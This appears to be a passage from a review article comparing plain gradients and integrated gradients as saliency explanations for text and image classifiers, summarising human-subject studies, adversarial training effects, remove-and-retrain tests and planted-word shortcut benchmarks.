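Both methods helped people predict the models a lot. Integrated gradients helped slightly more than plain gradients with the accurate model, but clearly less with the rule-following one. Without highlights, people hardly ever worked out the rule, even though they saw the model's answer every time.

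However, the highlights stayed on screen while people answered, and they marked the words that most affected where the model's answer began and ended. This is a severe case of label leakage, because the answer is a piece of the passage and may itself have been highlighted. The experiment therefore compares how plainly each map points to an answer the model has already given. The results are also less reliable than one might expect from 4,300 responses, because each cell of the table is based on about ten people, and González and colleagues tested for significance on averages per question, which leaves out the differences between people.

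In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and had to pick the one that would perform better. They could tell the accurate model from the rule-following one with either method (95% with integrated gradients, 89% with the plain gradient). When the accurate model was paired with a compressed version of BERT that scored about 20 points lower, people chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% of the time with integrated gradients, no better than chance. About half of the comments on integrated gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for the plain gradient. These results resemble the dog-breed study of 2020, in which people's ratings separated a good model from a faulty one only with the simpler maps, but they fit poorly with Lu and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients picks the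 most telling words.

### Taking the highlights away

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, hid the highlights when participants had to predict a model's answer. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time and BERT about 90%, so participants could not predict BERT's answers by judging the reviews themselves.

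The 173 participants each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. On a training review, a participant:

1. guessed whether the model had called the review genuine or fake;
2. saw the model's answer, its confidence and, in most groups, highlighted words;
3. had three minutes to edit the review so as to lower that confidence, without changing what it said about the stay, while the confidence and highlights updated with every edit.

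After every two training reviews, participants saw a test review, which worked the same way but had no highlights. This alternation made the task depend less on memory than Hase and Bansal's. Counting their edits, participants saw the model's response to about 225 different texts.

No explanation made people significantly better at predicting the model. People predicted BERT's label correctly 57.1% of the time without highlights and 56.6% with integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues computed the integrated gradients for the label that BERT had predicted. Using a statistical model, they estimated the effect at −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 3.1, so a gain of more than about three points is unlikely. The edits gave a more interesting result. The table shows the effect of integrated gradients compared with no highlights, in percentage points.

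| Measure | Training, highlights visible | Test, highlights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviews for which BERT changed its answer | +8.8 (0.6 to 16.9) | +1.2 (−6.7 to 9.1) |
| Average fall in BERT's confidence | +6.7 (0.7 to 12.6) | +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6) |

Integrated gradients therefore showed people which words to change in the review they were reading. The method compares a word with its absence, which is roughly what people test when they delete or replace one. The test on new reviews showed no sign that this knowledge carried over, though its intervals are wide enough to include a useful effect. LIME didn't help even in training, although its users were the most likely to start by replacing a highlighted word.

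The experiment had no plain-gradient group, so it can't rank the two methods. It does show that people could learn something lasting about BERT. One group saw highlights from a simple linear model that imitated BERT, along with the 40 words that this model associated most strongly with genuine or fake reviews. They changed BERT's answer on 31.6% of the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations. Yet even this group was no better at predicting BERT's answers. Asking people to guess one of two labels may not reveal partial knowledge, such as knowing that "my family" makes BERT more likely to label a review fake.

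A smaller experiment in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) shows how noisy these tests can be. Thirty people saw explanations for 40 film reviews and then predicted a classifier's output for 20 more without help. Those who had studied random highlights did best, at 75%, compared with 68% for LIME and 69% for attention. None of the differences was statistically significant.

### How readers misread highlighted words

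Readers don't take in everything an attribution shows. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short review sentences each, with words shaded in red. The researchers asked how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading already indicated the answer, and the researchers had assigned it at random, so nothing else about the word should have affected the ratings.

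A word's shade had by far the largest effect on how important people rated it, but they also gave higher ratings to words that were longer (up to about eight letters), expressed strong feeling, or appeared in short sentences. Ratings also rose gradually over the session. One participant gave a bright red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter, and so would miss the kind of oddity a saliency map is supposed to reveal.

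Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with real integrated gradients from a sentiment classifier and 60 new participants. Word length again distorted the ratings, as did word frequency and how a word's shade ranked within the sentence. The effect of emotional words did not reappear. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of length. The researchers didn't test plain-gradient scores, but people would presumably misread those too, since the distortions come from the words and the colouring. Readers will miss more of the explanation if a method highlights short words or punctuation than if it highlights long adjectives.

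Readers can also accept random highlights as evidence for a label. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people ten reviews that a relative of BERT had labelled positive or negative. Five reviews had the five words with the largest plain gradients highlighted, and the other five had random words from outside that top five highlighted. Participants judged whether the highlighted words supported the label. On average, they accepted 4.0 of the five gradient sets and 2.6 of the five random ones.

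Rahimi and Jain suspect that readers who can see the label invent a connection between it and the words. Even so, the difference between 4.0 and 2.6 means the plain gradient tended to pick words that people found relevant. But readers judged whether the words looked convincing, so a faithful map would have failed this test if the model relied on strange words.

The form of the explanation matters too. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) asked ten people with a background in computational linguistics to predict BERT's labels for film reviews and news items. They predicted correctly about 91% of the time when they saw integrated gradients heat maps. They did better on average when they read a few sentences by GPT-3.5 describing the same scores, even though those sentences sometimes misreported which words had scored highest. The study had no group that saw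 only the text, so we can't tell how much either version helped.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared machine highlights with human ones. They first had 40 people answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, some by highlighting the words that supported them. Another 136 people then judged whether each of eight answers was right, when four were wrong. Each group of 15 or 16 people saw either human highlights, highlights from integrated gradients or another gradient-based method, the answer alone highlighted, no highlights, or one of several written explanations. All believed everything came from an AI system.

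| Highlights | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 81% |
| None | 79% |
| Other gradient-based method | 73% |
| Human | 72% |
| Answer only | 72% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. However, people rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, and they took longer over each question with integrated gradients. Across the study, people who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to judge the answers less accurately. Participants could already see the model's answers, so they were checking them rather than predicting them, and no group saw plain gradients. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the unconvincing highlights from integrated gradients made people check the answers more carefully, although people with no highlights did almost as well.

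## Does the better method depend on the network?

In González and colleagues' experiment, the better method differed between the two BERT models, even though they had the same design. People predicted the accurate model slightly better with integrated gradients and the rule-following model clearly better with plain gradients. Most other comparisons across networks use automatic tests instead of people. In these tests, which method does better depends on the network's design, the data, and what the network has learned to rely on.

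### Training on altered images

Some networks train on images that software has altered to fool them, a technique called adversarial training. At each step, the software looks for the alteration that most increases the network's error without changing any pixel by more than a limit $\epsilon$. The network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. If $\epsilon$ is small, the alteration can lower a score $S$ by about

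$$\epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

because the software can move each pixel in whichever direction reduces the score. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient adds to this loss, so training favours networks that respond only to strong evidence.

Suppose a pixel on a dog's outline is 0.5 brighter than average in photographs of dogs, while a pixel in a faint texture is only 0.02 brighter. An ordinary network can gain a little accuracy from the faint pixel. But if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the alteration leaves the outline pixel 0.4 brighter than average and makes the faint one 0.08 darker, so the faint pixel now suggests the wrong class. A network that trains on such images does better if it ignores the faint pixel, and the gradient at that pixel falls to zero. The map then shows mostly features that a person can see.

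Adversarial training also tends to make the gradient steadier, since the network has to give the same answer to many slightly different images. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, worked out what limits the changes in a one-layer network $H(w^{\top}x)$. Between inputs $x$ and $x'$, the plain gradient changes by at most

$$\sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

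where $H''$ measures the curvature of the function $H$. The product $\sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in the formula for the gradient's safe distance. With less curvature, a gradient of a given size therefore predicts the direction of the effect for larger changes. Integrated gradients has a similar limit, which also depends on the distance to the reference input.

### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

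Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the most useful ones. They made two versions of each dataset. One kept only the pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and the other kept an equal share of pixels with the smallest gradients. They then trained new networks on each version. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the networks trained on those pixels should be more accurate.

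For ordinary networks, whether large gradients marked the more useful pixels depended on the data and the network's design. They did for a small network that read house numbers, but they did no better than a random ranking for a similar network that classified clothing. For ResNets trained on colour photographs, once fewer than 40% of the pixels remained, networks instead learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients. Gradients did much better for adversarially trained networks, where large gradients generally marked the more useful pixels on all four datasets, and the advantage grew as the alterations used in training became larger.

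To find out why plain gradients fail, Shah and colleagues built images from two blocks, one above the other. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other held a meaningless pattern of lines. The digit appeared at the top or bottom at random. Networks classified these images with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted only the digit.

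Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They proved that it can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. In a small experiment, each input had ten positions, and the evidence could appear in any of five. An ordinary network's gradient weighted all five equally, while an adversarially trained network's gradient marked only the position that held the evidence.

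The plain gradient is partly right here, since the network may respond to changes in the other positions, but it would mislead a viewer who wanted to know what decided this particular answer. Integrated gradients avoids this problem in the ten-position example when the reference is all zeros. The empty positions match the reference and receive no attribution, so all of it goes to the position with the evidence. The digit images are harder because the meaningless pattern contains white lines, which differ from a black reference and can still receive attribution.

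### Clearer maps and higher ratings

Bhusal and colleagues showed plain-gradient maps of 20 images to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Half the images showed clothing and half were small colour photographs. The maps came from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one that also slightly blurred its internal features. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students rated whether each map contained enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification.

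| Average rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When students compared the three networks' maps for the same image, 58% found the map from the network with blurring easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's. So training greatly affected how people judged the same saliency method. But the students never predicted an output, and their greater trust had little to do with accuracy. On the colour photographs, the ordinary network was right 90.9% of the time and the other two about 80.5%. Retraining also produces a different network, so it can't help someone predict one already in use.

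The students did not see integrated gradients maps, but Bhusal and colleagues compared the two methods with ROAD, an automatic test that removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures the fall in accuracy. Integrated gradients scored higher for all nine combinations of dataset and training. On the colour photographs, it scored 0.42 against the plain gradient's 0.20 for the ordinary network, and 0.49 against 0.23 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training made the plain gradient easier to read but did not close this gap.

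The researchers also measured how much a map changes relative to the change in the network's outputs, where a lower score is better and means a steadier map. For ordinary networks, integrated gradients was steadier on clothing, at 7.26 against 11.03 for the plain gradient, but the plain gradient was steadier on the colour photographs, at 2.33 against 4.25. The clothing network was a small, older design and the photograph network was a ResNet, so either the data or the design could explain the difference. Training can also change which method is steadier. When they combined adversarial training with a different kind of blurring, the plain gradient became steadier on clothing as well, at 10.01 against 11.94.

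### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained new networks on the damaged images to avoid testing networks on damage they had never seen. With 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph replaced at random, an existing ResNet-50 classified 0.5% of photographs correctly. New networks trained on such photographs classified 63.5% correctly, compared with 76.7% for networks trained and tested on intact ones.

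The team then replaced the pixels that each saliency method ranked highest and retrained the network. A good ranking should reduce accuracy more than replacing random pixels does. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided back-propagation all reduced it less than random replacement did, on general photographs, birds and food. With 90% of the pixels replaced, accuracy differed by at most 5.2 percentage points across the three methods on any dataset. On this test, the choice between plain and integrated gradients hardly mattered for a ResNet-50.

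Further processing of the scores mattered much more. Squaring them before ranking the pixels made the methods slightly better than random, which suggests that the original rankings were worse because they put strongly negative pixels last. Averaging squared scores over 15 noisy copies of the image helped far more, but ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did not help. Using plain gradients on the noisy copies gave the best results for general photographs and food.

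These results don't settle which maps are faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in both this test and ROAD, so part of a method's score may come from how blurry its maps are. The test also trains new networks each time, so its results apply more to a type of network and a dataset than to the particular network that produced the maps.

### Planted words in two kinds of text network

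The clearest reversal between network designs comes from a study of text classifiers. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted words that determined the correct label, then checked whether each method ranked those words highest. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read.

The researchers added special words to copies of film reviews and online comments, and labelled each copy by a rule. In the simplest rule, one special word determined the label. In another, that word counted only if a second special word was also present. In the third, the order of two special words determined the label. The researchers then trained the networks on a mixture of original and altered texts.

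To confirm that the networks used the rule, the researchers tested them on texts whose labels followed it. The networks scored at least 99.7%, while networks trained only on the original texts scored 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers therefore knew which words mattered, which is not known in most tests of faithfulness.

The table gives the share of planted words that each method placed at the top of its ranking, averaged over the three datasets. The plain gradient here is the length of each word's gradient vector.

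| Network and method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, plain gradient | 77% | 51% | 53% |
| LSTM, integrated gradients with zeros as reference | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| BERT, plain gradient | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| BERT, integrated gradients with zeros as reference | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| BERT, integrated gradients with mask tokens as reference | 80% | 57% | 60% |

Integrated gradients found more of the planted words than the plain gradient did in the LSTM, but the plain gradient did better in BERT, where it found nearly all of them. A better reference input helped integrated gradients on BERT, but they still found fewer planted words than the plain gradient. Using 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 made little difference.

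Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let signals bypass layers. The zero reference also seems to be a poor choice for BERT. With it, integrated gradients gave the same precision as input times gradient in all nine tests, so averaging along the path did not improve precision. This may be because BERT rescales its embeddings to a standard size before using them, so shrinking them towards zero changes little until they are almost zero.

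How a word's derivatives were combined mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the signed derivatives instead of taking the vector's length lowered the plain gradient's precision on BERT to between 34% and 46%. A signed score could show a reader which label a word supports, but here it would usually have highlighted the wrong word.

This result may help explain why plain gradients worked better for González and colleagues' rule-following model, which was also a BERT that relied on a simple cue. The agreement is only suggestive, because label leakage affected that experiment. Planted words are also easier to identify than the many weak cues in an ordinary review, and Bastings and colleagues trained each network only once.

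### When the data decide

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, used ordinary text without planted words. They adapted the remove-and-retrain test to account for redundant evidence and applied it to an LSTM and to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. If a review says "The movie is great. I really liked it", the network may still classify it correctly with "great" hidden, because "liked" is enough. They therefore hid a tenth of the words, retrained the network, computed new attributions and repeated the process.

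A score of 0 in the table means that a method did only as well as hiding random words, and a negative score means it did worse. A score of 100 would mean that accuracy fell immediately to the level it reaches when every word is hidden.

| Dataset | LSTM, plain gradient | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, plain gradient | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
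| Sentences from film reviews | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| Pairs of sentences | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes records | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Anaemia records | 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Artificial questions, task 1 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| Artificial questions, task 2 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| Artificial questions, task 3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

On the sentence pairs, the plain gradient was better for the LSTM and integrated gradients was better for RoBERTa. The 95% intervals don't overlap for either network, so this reversal is fairly secure. The order also changed on the anaemia records, but those intervals overlap. On the other six datasets, the same method led for both networks. Integrated gradients led on film reviews, and the plain gradient led on diabetes records and artificial questions. The better method therefore changed with the dataset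 more often than with the network's design.

The film reviews come from the same two collections that Bastings and colleagues used. For BERT-family networks, the plain gradient was better at finding planted words in these reviews, while integrated gradients was better at ranking words in the original reviews. The networks may have relied on different kinds of evidence in the two studies, but the tests also differed. Bastings and colleagues scored only the top one or two words, whereas Madsen and colleagues kept hiding words until none remained.

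Hiding words can also reveal the label. If a method marks "bad" in negative reviews and the software hides it there, any "bad" still visible probably belongs to a positive review, and a retrained network can learn to use this pattern. Madsen and colleagues saw this effect most clearly for RoBERTa on task 3 of the artificial questions, where integrated gradients scored −27.9, so that score may understate the method's faithfulness. They concluded that integrated gradients, which takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, was rarely worth the extra computation.

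*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* compares input times gradient with integrated gradients on networks that predict the next word. For example, a network might predict "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe". A method passes if the noun it ranks highest agrees with the predicted verb, as "companies" does. Similar tests check whether a pronoun's gender matches the people mentioned earlier.

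Averaged over the four datasets, integrated gradients passed 79% of these tests for an LSTM, and input times gradient passed 36%. For a QRNN, a related design, they passed 75% and 47%. For a transformer, the same type of network as BERT, they passed 80% and 68%. Averaging gradients along the path helped every network but helped the transformer least. SmoothGrad did better than both methods on the transformer in all four datasets.

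The same study trained smaller networks to imitate each of the original ones, then measured how well the maps of each pair agreed. For the transformer, the integrated gradients maps had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.45, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Implementation invariance guarantees identical maps only for networks whose outputs are identical, not merely similar. Someone who learned to read one network's maps might therefore have to learn again for a smaller network trained to imitate it.

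### Programs in place of readers

Tests with people are expensive to repeat for every network, so some researchers replace the person with a program. In *Evaluating Explanations*, a student network learns to predict the answers of a teacher network, a BERT model that classifies film reviews. The student trains on reviews that come with the teacher's answers and with highlights on the 10% of words that a saliency method ranks highest. It then predicts the teacher's answers to new reviews without highlights.

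One way to teach the student is to add a penalty during training whenever its attention weights differ from the highlights. The table shows how often students trained this way predicted the teacher's answer.

| Student and number of training reviews | No highlights | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1,000 | 91.5% | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| BERT, 2,000 | 92.6% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
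| Larger BERT, 1,000 | 92.6% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| Larger BERT, 2,000 | 93.0% | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| LSTM with attention, 1,000 | 78.2% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| LSTM with attention, 2,000 | 82.1% | 83.9% | 85.5% |

Averaged over the two amounts of training, the smaller BERT student scored 92.0% with plain gradients and 93.1% with integrated gradients. It scored about 92% without highlights, so plain gradients gave no measurable benefit. When more of the words were highlighted (20% or 40%), plain gradients lowered the student's accuracy after 2,000 reviews to 90.6%, while with integrated gradients it stayed above 93%.

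The researchers also tried a second way of teaching, in which the student had to predict the highlights as well as the answer. Across both ways and four kinds of student, integrated gradients beat the plain gradient in all 14 comparisons, though sometimes by only 0.1 points. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the student, but weaker evidence that it holds when explaining other networks, because the teacher was the same BERT model throughout.

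The results agree in direction with Lu and colleagues' guessing game, in which people recognised BERT's film reviews slightly better from the words chosen by integrated gradients. But there is little evidence that student networks can stand in for people who have to predict a model. Attention weights helped the students most, but they helped people no more than random highlights did in the same paper's small human experiment, which included neither gradient method.

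A student network also learns under very different conditions from people. It sees a thousand reviews or more and must take the highlights into account during training, whereas people usually see a few dozen examples and can ignore the highlights. Even if people gained as much as the BERT students did, about one percentage point, most human studies would not detect it. For instance, Arora and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews could not rule out a gain of that size.

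Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, used student networks to improve explanations. Their software trains a student on a teacher's answers and explanations, checks how well the student predicts the teacher without explanations, and adjusts the explanations to improve those predictions. It does this by changing a set of weights that determine which of the teacher's attention scores to use. They tried this on film reviews, photographs and ratings of machine translations.

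Student programs learned to predict the teacher network better from explanations designed for teaching than from plain gradients, input times gradient or integrated gradients. The researchers also showed people these explanations for photographs, but asked them how plausible the explanations looked, so it remains unknown whether they would help a person predict the network.
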